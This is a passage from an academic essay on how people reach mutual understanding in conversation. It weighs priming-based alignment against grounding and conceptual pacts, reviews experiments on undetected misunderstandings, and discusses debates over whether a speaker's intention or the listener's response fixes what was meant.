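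Pickering and Garrod write that the final interpretation of A's first description "is only established at the end of the first exchange", when the players agree on B's version, which sounds like the constitutive claim. But they explain the later trouble by saying that the players had interpreted "two along" differently all the way through. This implies that A already meant something by it and that B's version was only the operative meaning. A defender of the constitutive claim could point out that A described the same position first as one up and later as two up. A may not have had a settled way of counting upwards until B's mistake made him choose one.

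### Common ground without a model of the other person

Pickering and Garrod use "implicit common ground" for the information two people share as a result of interactive alignment. Each person either says or hears everything in the conversation, so the same things are fresh in both minds. What is easiest for the speaker to say is therefore usually easy for the listener to follow, so speakers can seem considerate without thinking about the listener.

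The theory treats repair in the same way. Listeners check whether a turn makes sense given their own picture of the situation, and if it doesn't, they repeat or reword it, as B did by asking "Two along from the bottom, which side?" They reason about what the other person knows only when this fails, or when they have a special purpose such as deception.

Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from speakers who fail to adapt when they should. Bard and colleagues found that speakers kept pronouncing a repeated expression less fully after they changed partners, although the new listener had not heard it. Anderson and Boyle (1994) found that speakers sometimes referred to things as if their partner already knew about them, even when the speakers knew that their partner could not see them.

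Boaz Keysar and colleagues (2000) tested listeners by seating each one across from a speaker, with a set of shelves between them. Panels hid some of the compartments from the speaker. Suppose the listener can see three candles, and the smallest is hidden from the speaker. If the speaker asks for "the small candle", they must mean the medium-sized one, since it is the smaller of the two they can see. Listeners considered the hidden object at first, even though they knew the speaker couldn't see it.

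Horton and Keysar (1996) found a similar pattern in speakers. Under time pressure, speakers described things according to what they themselves could see, but with more time they often took the listener's view into account. Keysar's explanation is that people start from their own perspective and adjust it afterwards.

Hanna and colleagues (2003) found instead that listeners looked less at an object if they knew that the speaker was unaware of it, and that this difference appeared in the earliest moments of comprehension. Pickering and Garrod reply that the task was repetitive and used few objects, and that listeners were told explicitly who knew what, so they could develop a strategy they would not use in natural conversation. This may be right, but Keysar's shelves are artificial too. People sitting at a table can usually see much the same things, so listeners have little practice at ignoring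 a candle in plain view. Together, the experiments suggest that listeners sometimes rule out early on what the speaker can't know about, but that they don't always do so.

### Agreements with a particular person

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark explained convergence differently in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996). They argued that two people who settle on an expression have made a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to think of the thing in a certain way. In their experiments, one person told another which pictures to pick out. When there were several shoes, the pair needed a precise name, such as "the pennyloafer". They often kept using that name when there was only one shoe, although "the shoe" would have been enough. Speakers who then got a new partner were more likely to go back to the simpler name.

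Priming explains why people keep saying "pennyloafer" after using it recently, but not why they would drop it with a new partner, since they have used the word just as recently.

Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, tested whether listeners also treat such names as agreements with a particular person. Each listener worked with a speaker who was secretly helping the researchers, and the two came to call an object something like "the shiny cylinder". Then the same speaker or a different speaker referred to the object again, using either the old name or a new name, such as "the silver pipe".

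Listeners looked at the object and touched it equally quickly when they heard the old name, whoever was speaking. They were slower to look at it when the original speaker used the new name than when the new speaker did. The researchers think that listeners expected the original speaker to keep saying "the shiny cylinder" unless she meant something else, but had no such expectation of the new speaker. Brennan and Metzing (2004) wrote in a commentary that the theory of interactive alignment had ignored partner-specific effects.

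The result is good evidence that listeners remember who used a name, but weaker evidence that they have made an agreement. A familiar voice may simply remind the listener of "the shiny cylinder", which then interferes with the new name. This would slow listeners down even if they never thought about what the speaker had agreed to. The old name also helped listeners just as much when it came from a speaker who had no part in establishing it, which fits a simple memory account better than an agreement.

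Kronmüller and Barr (2015), in *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, combined the results of ten published experiments of this kind. Listeners did better with an established name than with a new one. They did worse with a new name when it came from the original speaker rather than a different one, and better with an established name when the original speaker used it. Metzing and Brennan had not detected this last effect. The three effects differed in size and appeared at different times as listeners processed the expression. Kronmüller and Barr conclude that common ground accounts for only a minor part of the pattern. Most of the benefit of a shared name therefore seems to come from ordinary memory, as Pickering and Garrod would expect, but the speaker's identity also matters, which their theory did not predict.

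### Do people converge in ordinary conversation?

In most of these experiments, people repeatedly describe the same few things. Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, looked for convergence in two collections of recorded everyday talk in Britain, one with 6,616 turns by 92 people and the other with 95,169 turns by 2,020 people.

They measured how much sentence structure each turn shared with each of the other person's previous five turns, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate how much structure unrelated turns share by chance, they also created artificial conversations by keeping one person's turns and replacing the other's with randomly chosen turns from elsewhere. They adjusted for repeated words, because people who use the same verb will often use the same structure with it.

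After this adjustment, people repeated the structure of the turn they were answering less than chance predicts, by 0.024 in the smaller collection and 0.011 in the larger one. These differences are small, but priming predicts the opposite effect. By the third turn back, repetition was close to chance. People didn't repeat their own structures more than chance predicts either. Even words matched much less than descriptions of conversation as highly repetitive suggest. In the larger collection, about 9% matched from turn to turn, only three percentage points above chance.

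Healey and colleagues suggest that people diverge because they have to respond to what the other person said. In one exchange, a speaker says, "And it's Eileen's anniversary as well today," and the other replies, "Oh bugger Eileen!" The second speaker repeats the name but uses a different kind of sentence, as people often must when they answer a question, disagree or pass judgement.

Pickering and Garrod could object that the adjustment for repeated words removes part of the effect they predict, since on their theory shared words help cause shared structure. But the adjustment alone would not push the remaining repetition below chance. They could also say that priming still operates and that other pressures hide it. Healey and colleagues accept something like this, since they think the need to respond productively normally overwhelms the priming found in laboratories. They also allow that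 particular structures may behave differently, including the two ways of describing the cowboy and the banana, which are rare in ordinary conversation. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against priming as the main source of understanding than against priming itself.

The activity probably matters too. Healey and colleagues discuss work by Reitter and colleagues, who found that people repeated each other's structures more than chance when describing routes face to face, but less than chance when discussing set topics on the telephone. Two people in a maze take turns doing the same job, so similar sentences suit them both, but they suit a storyteller and a listener less well because their jobs differ.

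Copying may also help only when people copy the right things. Riccardo Fusaroli and colleagues (2012), in *Coming to Terms*, had pairs of people discuss what each had seen in a brief visual display and agree on an answer. Pairs performed better if they matched each other's ways of expressing confidence, which helped them decide whose judgement to trust. Matching each other's words indiscriminately did not help. *Who Accommodates Whom?*, a study of conversations between people and AI systems, reviews research showing that as people solved problems together, they matched each other less in words and sentence structure and more in meaning. We would expect the opposite from Pickering and Garrod's theory, in which matching meanings depends partly on matching words.

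Researchers increasingly study voices, gestures and brain activity as well as transcripts, but they do not always find convergence there. *Interpersonal Agreement and Disagreement During Face-to-Face Dialogue* reports that only some pairs became more alike in pronunciation. The researchers suspect that having the pairs speak in 15-second turns may have disrupted a subtle effect. Studies of gesture are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what counts as a match, as Marlou Rasenberg and colleagues point out in *Alignment in Multimodal Interaction* (2020). A listener might copy the shape of a gesture at once, or express the same idea later with a different gesture, and these may have different causes.

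### After a misunderstanding

Both theories predict that when a conversation goes well, people will end up using the same expressions. Their predictions differ more clearly when an expression has failed.

Priming alone would lead people to repeat a failed expression, because they have just heard it. Young children seem to do this. Garrod and Clark (1993) found that seven-year-olds playing the maze game kept to their partner's kind of description even when they needed a new one. Older children and adults were more likely to introduce a new kind of description when they had not understood the last one. Pickering and Garrod conclude that adults have learned to override the automatic process when it isn't working.

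But adults may consider what the other person has in mind before simpler methods have failed. Annie had to work out which set Zebrach was thinking of before she could tell him that she meant the roads and not the shelters. On Pickering and Garrod's account, we might expect her to reword her question first and diagnose his mistake only if that didn't help. They could reply that the diagnosis was easy because Zebrach was pointing at the shelters on a map. His pointing did make it easier, but Annie still used the diagnosis in her first attempt to correct him.

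The theories also lead to different predictions about how Annie will ask the next day which roads are closed. If she has a pact with Zebrach, she can ask him about "the closed ones", but she will mention roads when she asks anyone else. If she relies only on what comes easily to her, she will be equally brief with everybody. The evidence on changes of partner is mixed. Speakers don't restore their full pronunciation for someone new, but the studies by Clark and his colleagues show that they do change their wording. Pronunciation may be too quick and habitual to adjust for each listener, while choosing a name leaves more time to consider who is listening.

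Conversation analysts question the assumption, behind both theories, that people need matching mental contents to understand each other. Albert and de Ruiter say that repair restores the progress of a conversation and need not produce such a match. They discuss a case in which a customer calls something "wales" and the salesman calls it "threads" in his answer, without remarking on the difference. Both then use "threads". Priming may explain why the customer would adopt the salesman's word, but not why the salesman avoided the customer's. He was correcting the customer, tactfully enough that they didn't have to stop and discuss it.

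### Can the theories be combined?

Even in 2004, Pickering and Garrod accepted that people reason about each other's knowledge when necessary, so the dispute is over how often they do it. In their reply to critics, *The interactive-alignment model* (2004), they still argued that such reasoning plays a minimal role. Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus (2004), two of the critics, argued that a model of dialogue must represent what speaker and hearer are committed to separately as well as jointly, which takes more than priming. A and B in the maze illustrate this point, because a record of the words they had both accepted would not show that they were counting differently.

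Pickering and Garrod gave monitoring a larger role in their book *Understanding Dialogue* (2021). They describe two people as jointly controlling a shared workspace, which contains the words, gestures and objects that both can perceive and respond to. Each person predicts what will come next, keeps track of whether the two of them seem to understand each other, and comments on this with words like "okay" or "what?" This brings the theory much closer to grounding, although it still explains much of people's convergence by priming.

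Such a combination is probably right in outline. People need a quick way to choose words in the fraction of a second between turns, and a way to notice when a word has failed. But a theory with both processes could explain any result. Researchers could credit the automatic process when listeners ignore what a speaker knows, and a strategy when listeners take it into account. Pickering and Garrod's response to Hanna and colleagues comes close to this. To avoid it, they would have to predict when people will start to reason about their partner, for instance after how many failed attempts.

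Copying can also make misunderstandings harder to notice. Pickering and Garrod acknowledge that two people may both talk about "John" without realising they mean different Johns. When the radio host and his caller argued about Vietnam, both said "there", so neither had any obvious reason to ask which country the other meant.

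## How often do people misunderstand each other without noticing?

The radio host and his caller could tell that something was wrong, because they ended up shouting. Other conversations run smoothly even though the speakers have not understood each other. These are harder to study because nobody begins a repair, so researchers have mostly had to create them on purpose.

### Answers from a table of random numbers

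In one of Garfinkel's experiments, students interpreted random answers as advice. According to ReviseSociology's *Ethnomethodology* (2024), students at a university department of psychiatry agreed to try what they thought was a new form of psychotherapy. Each student described a personal problem and then put questions over an intercom to a counsellor in the next room, who answered only "yes" or "no". The counsellor was an impostor whose answers followed a table of random numbers. The students made sense of the answers even when one seemed to contradict another.

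Garfinkel used the experiment to illustrate what he called the documentary method of interpretation, in which people treat a remark as a sign of an underlying pattern and then use that pattern to interpret the remark. A student who believes a professional has thought about the problem will look for the reason behind a surprising "no".

The students had good reason to expect sensible answers, and "yes" or "no" will fit almost any yes-or-no question. Even so, the experiment is a problem for a simple version of the constitutive claim. The students took the answers as advice and nobody corrected them, yet it is hard to believe that this turned entries in a random table into advice. A defender can fairly reply that the impostor was in no position to correct anyone, so the two-sided process never took place, but the students could not have told that it was missing.

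### Crossed conversations

In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had two students in separate rooms chat freely by instant message for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. Some pairs had to find colour differences between their two copies, and others discussed which of the five they would most and least like to spend a day with. Meanwhile, another pair chatted about a cartoon of five different people. Four times, for 30 seconds each time, the software swapped the partners, so that each student was writing to someone in the other pair. Every incoming message was still labelled "Partner".

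In one of these chats, a student wrote "she looks like a singer" about a blonde woman in the cartoon, and the software delivered the message to a student in the other pair. That student asked who looked like a singer. By then the swap was over, so the question went to the student's real partner, who had never made the remark. The partner answered that it was Cleopatra, who seemed to be holding a microphone. The student who had asked saw the remark, the question and the answer together on screen, where they looked like a successful repair.

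After the chat, the researchers explained that some participants had received messages meant for somebody else, and offered each student three dollars for correctly guessing whether this had happened to them. Six students gave inconsistent answers. Of the other 34, 13 (38%) thought that all their messages had come from their partner. Some of them may have received nothing obviously out of place, and when Galantucci and Roberts also left out the doubtful cases, 8 of 26 (31%) had missed the swaps. Four judges who read the transcripts spotted the swaps much more easily, misclassifying only 5 of the 40 crossed conversations.

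The true share could be higher, because in chats without any swaps, 6 of 20 students wrongly said that they had received a stranger's messages, so some of those who seemed to notice a swap were probably guessing. It could also be lower, because a student might have found a message odd and blamed a careless partner. Among students who denied a swap, the researchers excluded only those who had reported trouble in answer to all three earlier questions, so some of the 13 may have noticed something strange without suspecting its cause. The sample is also small, so the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to over a half.

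In a follow-up with more control over what went wrong, *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016) replaced one message from each student with a false one, such as "of these six Oprahs kind of an icon for women like me". The false message named someone who was not in the picture for half the students, and for the rest it conflicted with the gender of their partner, whom they had met before the chat. The students then had to find the false message in a transcript, which made lucky guesses easier to detect. The researchers excluded students whose answers they considered unreliable, including one who had guessed correctly that there was a false message, but only because his partner mentioned watching *Inglourious Basterds*. Of the remaining 68 students, 26 (38%) had not noticed the false message.

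*Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech* (Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci, 2016) suggests that people do no better face to face. Thirty students discussed questions such as whether they would rather live on a tree or in a cave with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. At some point the partner clearly said, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." When an experimenter interrupted a minute later, twenty students thought that nobody had said anything nonsensical. Of the ten who thought somebody had, only one could pick the sentence out of a list.

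Some of the other students may have noticed the sentence and forgotten it, since nonsense is hard to remember. The sentence is also an odd test of understanding, because it had no meaning to understand and the students lost nothing by ignoring it.

### Noticing and saying nothing

Some of these students may have noticed a problem and kept quiet, as people sometimes do to avoid the trouble of correcting it. YU News' *Dr. Bruno Galantucci Investigates the Faithfulness Assumption* summarises a later experiment by Galantucci and colleagues in which a researcher's accomplice told each participant to "pick up the skask" from a tray of six objects and move it to a particular place. "Skask" is not a word, so nobody could follow the instruction properly without asking what it meant, yet 29 of the 48 participants went ahead anyway.

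They did this more often when a wrong choice was unlikely to show. That should have made little difference if they had not noticed the strange word, so some of them probably knew that they had not understood. This makes the results of the chat experiments harder to interpret. It also means that if researchers assume that anyone who doesn't ask a question has understood, they will sometimes be wrong about people who could have told them otherwise.

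People seem to be better at noticing misunderstandings when their task depends on accuracy. In *Are people sensitive to problems in communication?*, partners took turns describing shapes for each other to identify, over 72 trials. Listeners were less confident on trials where they had misunderstood, though lower confidence does not mean that they noticed the mistake. They had also misunderstood more often on trials where they asked for clarification, which suggests that they tended to ask when they needed to.

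### Speakers who think they have been understood

Speakers are poor judges of whether they have conveyed what they meant. Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly tested this in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002). Speakers said sentences they knew to be ambiguous aloud, trying to convey one of the meanings, and then estimated whether the listener had understood. One sentence was "Angela shot the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man could have the gun.

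Schonwlad's university news report, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, gives some of the figures. Listeners misunderstood 39% of the time, and in 46% of those cases the speaker apparently thought they had understood. When listeners had understood, speakers thought they had been misunderstood in only 12% of cases. (The news report describes the 46% as a share of the cases where speakers thought they had succeeded, but this cannot be right given the other two figures.) These numbers imply that speakers expected to be understood about 72% of the time and were understood 61% of the time.

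Listeners were as confident when wrong as when right. Observers who listened to recordings and knew what the speaker intended did not systematically overestimate the speaker's success. Keysar thinks the effort of speaking makes it hard for speakers to recognise how unclear their words are to others.

Listeners can be even more overconfident than speakers. In an experiment quoted in Language Log's *Illusions of understanding*, Chinese listeners thought they had identified a speaker's intended meaning 85% of the time, 41 percentage points too high. The speakers overestimated the listeners' success by 26 points. American listeners who knew no Chinese also overestimated how well they had understood recordings of the same speakers. Familiarity can make listeners more overconfident. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italians overestimated their understanding more with Spanish than with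 a Chinese dialect, apparently because Spanish made them more confident.

These experiments exaggerate the problem in one respect. In a conversation, earlier talk would usually make clear who had the gun, and the listener's reply might reveal a mistake. Keysar and Henly's speakers had to judge their success without an ordinary reply. Their results therefore help explain why speakers don't take more care beforehand, but they don't show how many misunderstandings remain after the next few turns.

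### Repairing the wrong word

Misunderstandings can survive even when somebody asks for clarification. In the argument about Vietnam and Korea, which Schegloff presents as a breakdown that repair failed to catch, the caller asked the host, "What do you mean?" The host answered, "U.N. doctrine," which was indeed the phrase he objected to, but the misunderstanding came from the word "there".

The host then told the caller to check his facts. Checking facts alone could not help, because each man was right about the country he had in mind. Schegloff warns that the same kind of breakdown can happen between a husband and wife, or two heads of state, with far more serious consequences.

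### From the laboratory to ordinary talk

None of these studies can show how often people misunderstand each other in everyday life, because the researchers planted the problems and measured how many people missed them. Counts of repair, such as the figure of one clarification request every 1.4 minutes, do measure frequency, but they include only the trouble that a listener raised.

People may notice more misunderstandings outside the laboratory, since the students in the chats were talking to strangers and had little to lose if they misunderstood. Someone who misunderstands where to meet a friend will find out when the friend isn't there. But many ordinary misunderstandings are much less obvious than a sudden mention of Oprah. Knowing the other person well does not necessarily help. Carter, Epley and colleagues found in *Closeness-communication bias* that people who tried to convey a particular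 meaning with an ambiguous phrase overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger.

The kind of conversation probably matters more than whether it takes place in a laboratory. Galantucci and Roberts note that pilots and control towers follow strict protocols when a plane is landing, and take this as a sign that passing on information accurately requires a lot of effort. People who are chatting may care more about getting on with each other than about accuracy. It would be reasonable to apply the experiments' percentages to small talk between students, but not to a conversation about a medicine dose. The experiments do establish that a conversation can go smoothly even when someone has seriously failed to understand.

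### Was anything achieved?

Conversation analysts may not see unnoticed misunderstanding as a problem. Albert and de Ruiter describe understanding as people treating what they can observe as sufficient to go on with what they are doing. In their view, if people later turn out to have different accounts of what was said, the conversation was still successful enough at the time, and talking about the difference is a new episode. Schegloff likewise holds that the participants, not outside analysts, judge whether they have understood each other well enough given their circumstances.

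This account fits the chats about famous people well. The student who learned that Cleopatra looked like a singer could carry on with the task, and it hardly mattered that the original remark was about somebody else. The account also resembles Clark and Schaefer's view that people need to understand each other only well enough for their current purposes.

Misunderstandings can go unnoticed in survey interviews. Suppose an interviewer asks whether you have bought any furniture this year. You have bought a floor lamp, so you say yes, and the interviewer records this and moves on, but the survey's definition of furniture excludes lamps. In 1997, Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad compared interviewers who had to keep to the wording of the questions with interviewers who could explain what the words meant. In straightforward cases, respondents answered accurately either way. In complicated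 cases like the lamp, they were much more accurate when interviewers could explain, but the interviews took considerably longer.

You and the interviewer were both content to go on, but you both knew that the survey was supposed to produce an accurate count. By that standard, you had not understood the question well enough, and neither of you realised it. People can therefore treat an understanding as sufficient for their purpose when it isn't. The interviewer was asking on behalf of the survey's authors and you answered on that basis, so the count was a purpose you shared, although a conversation analyst could object that it belonged to the authors, who were not in the conversation.

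A response is still evidence of how someone understood what was said, but it can be weak evidence. Your "yes" fits whether or not you think a lamp is furniture, so it shows very little about how you understood the word. "Yes, a lamp" would have revealed the problem at once.

According to the accountability claim, you are now accountable for having said that you bought furniture. But if the researchers complained, you could fairly reply that nobody had told you lamps didn't count. You and the interviewer had settled that you had answered the question, but not what it covered. The exchange may have had no operative meaning on this point, because the interviewer may never have thought about lamps.

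This example is a bigger problem for the constitutive claim. If going on without objection is enough to determine what the question meant, you answered it correctly and there was no misunderstanding for an explanation to remove. A stricter version could require both people to understand the question in the same way. But then whether they have achieved a meaning depends on what each of them privately takes "furniture" to include, and Garfinkel wanted to explain common understanding without comparing the contents of people's minds.

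## Does the response settle what was meant, or only reveal it?

The floor lamp example is a problem for the view that people create a meaning just by continuing without objecting. Robert Arundale, a communication scholar, gives a fuller account of what a response contributes, and uses it to argue that the speaker's intention does not determine the meaning of an utterance.

### A meaning that two people produce

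*Against (Gricean) intentions at the heart of human interaction* (Arundale, 2008) begins with the old idea that speakers encode meanings in words and hearers decode them. Researchers in pragmatics gave this up, and many now follow Grice in saying that hearers recognise what the speaker intended. Arundale thinks they changed too little, because on both views one person has a meaning in mind and the other has to recover it.

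Arundale developed his alternative in *Communicating & Relating* (2020). Haugh's *On understandings of intention* (2012) uses Arundale's terms to analyse a conversation between Chris and Emma, an acupuncturist he has just met. Emma has been explaining how well the needles work. Chris asks, "Can you fix patellar tendonitis?" (a painful knee condition), and laughs briefly. Emma says nothing for 1.7 seconds, then answers, "Maybe, yeah." Chris says "Yeah?", she asks "You got that?", and he confirms that he has the condition. About a minute later she tells him she could probably improve it, and he asks for her card.

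Applied to Chris's question, Arundale's argument runs as follows:

1. Each person's first understanding of the question is provisional, because neither has yet compared it with the other's response. This includes Chris. He may feel sure how Emma will take his question, but he has not yet found out.
2. An understanding becomes operative once the person who holds it has assessed it in the light of the other's response. Chris can do this when Emma asks, "You got that?"
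3. The two people's understandings depend on each other. Chris concludes that Emma is thinking about treatment because she asks whether he has the condition. She asks because of what she made of his "Yeah?", which was his reaction to her "Maybe, yeah."
4. So Chris's intention could not have fixed the meaning of the question by itself.

Arundale calls the result non-additive. The combined weight of two people is additive, because we can weigh them separately and add the figures. A tennis rally is non-additive, because each shot depends on the other player's last one, so we couldn't reconstruct the rally from separate descriptions of the players. Similarly, we couldn't work out what Chris and Emma made of the question by adding his intention to her interpretation.

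The premises are plausible, but the conclusion depends on which meaning Arundale has in mind. Haugh's list of the inferences that Chris and Emma make starts with Chris's expectation of how Emma will take the question, which doesn't depend on her reply. Grice could locate Chris's speaker meaning in that expectation and say that the rest of the list concerns what Chris and Emma did with the question. On that view, the exchange can be non-additive even though what Chris meant was settled before Emma replied.

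It is also unclear whose meaning the process produces. An operative interpretation, in Arundale's sense, belongs to one person. According to *The Conjoint Co-constituting Model of Communicating*, a chapter of his book, producing such interpretations does not create "intersubjectivity", the usual term for a shared understanding. This caution is sensible because the two men who argued about Vietnam had each tested an interpretation against several responses. But if two people can reach different operative interpretations, the process doesn't always give a single answer to what the speaker meant.

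### Is the speaker's intention still needed?

Wedgwood (2011), in *The individual in interaction*, defended intention against Arundale and Haugh. He argues that whatever emerges from a conversation comes from what individuals contribute, so we also need to explain how they produce and interpret single utterances. He thinks some theories of individual interpretation can already accommodate the way understanding changes as people talk. His example is Relevance Theory, which holds that listeners look for an interpretation that is worth the effort of finding it.

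Wedgwood also thinks his opponents attack too narrow an idea of intention. He uses "intention" to mean roughly what a speaker wants to get across with an utterance at the time, which may be vague or even subconscious. He says that without an intention of this kind, speakers would have no basis for choosing their words, and we could not define a misunderstanding. He calls some notion of this kind "ineliminable" and argues that the interactional models implicitly rely on it.

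Wedgwood and Haugh disagree about Chris's question. Haugh argued that it could have been a step towards asking for treatment, a teasing challenge, or both, and that it was unproductive to speculate about which Chris intended. Wedgwood then proposed other possibilities, including that Chris was being vague on purpose or wanted to change the subject.

Haugh's reply is a good example of what a transcript can establish. Just over a minute earlier, Emma had responded to Chris's questions about acupuncture with "Oh come on", and he had asked "Does it work?" with the same kind of laugh. So she had reason to hear a tease this time too. Chris was still talking about what acupuncture can do, so he had not changed the subject. Also, when a question seems to lead up to a request, people often respond with an offer, as Emma eventually did.

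Chris may still have been vague on purpose. Haugh sees very little evidence that he was, because Chris and Emma arrived at the offer in the normal way. But the normal way also suits someone who wants an offer and would rather not ask for it, and such a person has a good reason to be vague.

Haugh has a stronger objection to subconscious intentions. Wedgwood mentions speakers whose accents move closer to the other person's. If this counts as communicating an intention even when neither person is aware of it, nobody could ever show that an intention was absent. Wedgwood could give up such cases without much loss, though, since Annie knew that she wanted to hear about roads.

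In *On understandings of communication*, Arundale (2012) answered that Wedgwood's rebuttal fails because it rests on assumptions about encoding and decoding that Wedgwood had not examined. This may explain why the two misunderstand each other, but it is not a reason to prefer Arundale's assumptions. More usefully, Haugh reports from the same reply that he and Arundale had both said that studying individuals and single utterances is necessary but not sufficient, and that in their view Wedgwood misrepresented this. If so, the two sides have less to disagree about. Wedgwood can accept that a conversation involves more than individual intentions, and his opponents need only deny that every utterance has an intention that fixes its meaning.

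### Three turns and a hint

Elder and Haugh take over Arundale's distinction between provisional and operative understandings, and they also keep track of what each person privately thinks. They choose one utterance by a speaker, A, and follow how A and the other person, B, understand it:

1. A has a private understanding of how B will take the utterance.
2. By speaking, A makes one or more understandings publicly available.
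3. B privately concludes something about what A meant.
4. B responds, which makes B's understanding public.
5. A privately compares this with what A expected.
6. A speaks again, which makes public how A thinks B has understood.

At the last step, A can correct B, confirm that B was right, or adopt B's understanding in place of what A first had in mind. Confirming and adopting can sound the same, so Elder and Haugh don't infer what A first had in mind from what A finally accepts. People often don't need the last step, because B's response is enough for both to presume that they understand each other.

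The model is especially useful for hints, such as Sirl's question outside the bathroom, because people who hint leave themselves room to deny that they asked for anything.

| What happens | Understanding of Sirl's question that it makes public |
|---|---|
| Sirl asks what time Michael is leaving | A question about the time, and possibly a wish to use the bathroom first |
| Michael says in about an hour, and asks whether Sirl is in a hurry | A question about the time, then possibly a wish to go first |
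| Sirl says, "No, no. Just asking" | Only a question about the time |
| Sirl stays where he is, and after two seconds Michael offers him the bathroom | A wish to go first |
| Sirl says, "Yeah, sure, if you don't mind" | He would like to go first, but he still hasn't said that he was asking |

After three turns, the public answer is that Sirl was only asking about the time. If the third turn always settled what was meant, Michael would have had no reason to keep thinking about the bathroom. He makes his offer because he still suspects what Sirl has just denied, and because Sirl hasn't moved. So we need the private side of the model to explain what Michael does in public.

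In another of Elder and Haugh's examples, a different Emma tells Gladys that she has only a tiny piece of fish and may have to go to the store. Gladys knows that Emma dislikes driving. She is going to phone in an order and asks, "Can I add anything for you?" Emma says, "Oh honey thanks I think I'll ah let Guy go", and then "Maybe get some fish." Gladys says, "Okay." Elder and Haugh read Emma's reply as a refusal followed by a hedged acceptance. On their reading, Emma gets her fish while resisting the suggestion that she had been hinting for an offer.

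But "Maybe get some fish" could also be the end of Emma's sentence about Guy, in which case he will buy the fish and she has refused the offer throughout. Gladys's "Okay" fits either reading. The two women presumably knew which one Emma meant, perhaps from her tone of voice, but we can't tell from the words of the third turn.

Sometimes people need more than three turns to agree on how to take a remark. Mike is eating biscuits with his old music teacher, Mary. She says she hasn't got him a plate but there's one in the cupboard if he wants one. He takes this as an offer and says he should be okay. She asks, "You alright?" He then asks whether she wants a plate. She starts to say yes, breaks off, and explains that it's "less messier actually". Mike says "Okay" and gets a plate for each of them. By now they are treating Mary's first remark as a request for two plates.

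Mary may have wanted two plates from the start, or only after she saw Mike making a mess. On Grice's account, she hinted at a request in the first case, while in the second she made an offer and later wanted something else. Elder and Haugh's model gives the same result for both, and they write that "it doesn't really matter what Mary intended". That is reasonable if we want to know why Mike went to the cupboard, but it leaves out a difference that Mary could probably have told us about.

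### Sentences with two speakers

When one person begins a sentence and another finishes it, no single speaker seems to have intended the whole. In 2011 the linguists Eleni Gregoromichelaki, Ruth Kempson and their colleagues argued that people build meaning as a sentence unfolds, whether they are speaking or listening, so a listener can take over partway through without first working out what the speaker was going to say. Suppose a mother tells her son, "You'll do your homework, then wash the dishes, and then", and he finishes, "you'll give me ten pounds?" His ending fits her grammar, but he is not trying to guess what she had in mind.

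In a passage that Haugh quotes, Gregoromichelaki and colleagues conclude that recognising speakers' intentions is "not a necessary condition of human interaction". The son's ending supports this, since he could produce it without knowing her plans for the rest of the afternoon, but it gives less support to the constitutive claim. His words do not mean that she intended to pay him, and she would say she hadn't if he asked for the money.

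Sentences that one person begins and another finishes are a better case when the first speaker accepts the ending. Haugh found that people who begin such sentences hold themselves primarily accountable for the whole. This fits the woman who accepted a man's ending to her remark about planning consent. If she had run out of words, accepting his ending would have added something to what she was saying.

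Grice could describe this exchange without saying that the man's words determined what she meant. Her "yes" is also an utterance by which she means something. On this description, she began with an incomplete thought and then meant a complete one. The man's suggestion helped cause the change, much as reading a book might have. A defender of the constitutive claim needs a case in which the response changes what the first utterance meant, not just what the speaker means next.

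### Objections to the constitutive claim

People who say "That's not what I meant" seem to be reporting an earlier fact. Listeners use the past tense in the same way. In an exchange that Haugh takes from Levinson, A asks whether B is going to Popper's talk that afternoon. B apologises and says not today, and A says, "Ah okay." B then says, "You wanted me to record it didn't you", and A laughs and says yes. They both talk about the wish as if it existed before anyone mentioned it.

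Wedgwood argues from such remarks that people use speakers' intentions to tell whether communication has succeeded. Haugh replies that when people dispute what someone meant, they are arguing about what they can hold the speaker to. They also appeal to the meaning of the words, the context and custom, so talk about intentions is not direct evidence of a mental state behind every utterance.

This warning is fair because people do misreport what they meant, but they can do so only if there is a fact about what they meant. When James the janitor said he had been kidding about his "thing", his friends could wonder whether that was true. If his saying so had settled what he meant once they let it pass, they would have had nothing left to wonder about. The evidential claim easily fits this, and so does the accountability claim, since his friends might go on treating the remark as a joke even if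 they doubted him. The constitutive claim is plausible only where speakers had not decided what they meant, as with Grice's philosopher and his unclear passage.

Haugh says that the intention to seek treatment cannot be located at any one point in Chris's conversation with Emma. Chris may still have had that intention, because a transcript doesn't record everything that is true of a speaker.

Elder and Haugh do not draw that conclusion, and they recommend other methods for studying what people privately understand. Arundale's argument doesn't depend on it either, because he starts from how people's interpretations affect one another. So the objection doesn't affect the evidential and accountability claims, and it defeats the constitutive claim only if someone defends that claim by pointing out that the recording showed no intention.

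Haugh also draws on ideas that don't come from recordings. Some researchers think that listeners often rely on how people normally use an expression instead of working out what this speaker intends. The psychologist Raymond Gibbs argues that ironic remarks can begin to form before the speaker is aware of intending irony. Both ideas count against the view that speakers consciously plan each meaning and listeners reconstruct the plan. But Grice never required conscious planning, and a listener's shortcut can lead to the correct meaning only if there is one.

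Levinson (2006), in *Cognition at the heart of human interaction*, thinks much of the quarrel about the mind's role in conversation rests on a misconception. Conversation analysts already describe how people design a turn for a particular listener and anticipate what comes next, both of which take much thought. Levinson recommends separating what each individual brings to a conversation from what emerges between them, and he counts intention recognition among the most important things individuals bring.

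Leslie's telephone call to Mary helps explain why. If Mary had not realised that Leslie was leading up to something, the talk about friends in Bristol would have seemed pointless. Haugh would say that Leslie had a long-range goal, which is different from the intention that Grice attached to each utterance. He argues that in the exchange about Popper's talk, the listener could see the point of the question only by supposing that the speaker wanted a favour. This is a good reason not to interpret each utterance separately, but it gives listeners more intentions to recognise.

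Hints and lies both seem to require an intention that the speaker keeps private. Elder and Haugh describe Sirl as "actively working to avoid" the inference that he wants Michael to let him go first, which makes little sense unless Sirl had something to conceal. Haugh prefers to say that speakers "prompt" offers, because "hint" assumes an intention that nobody can be sure of. That seems right for Emma and her fish, but it doesn't explain why Sirl kept standing there.

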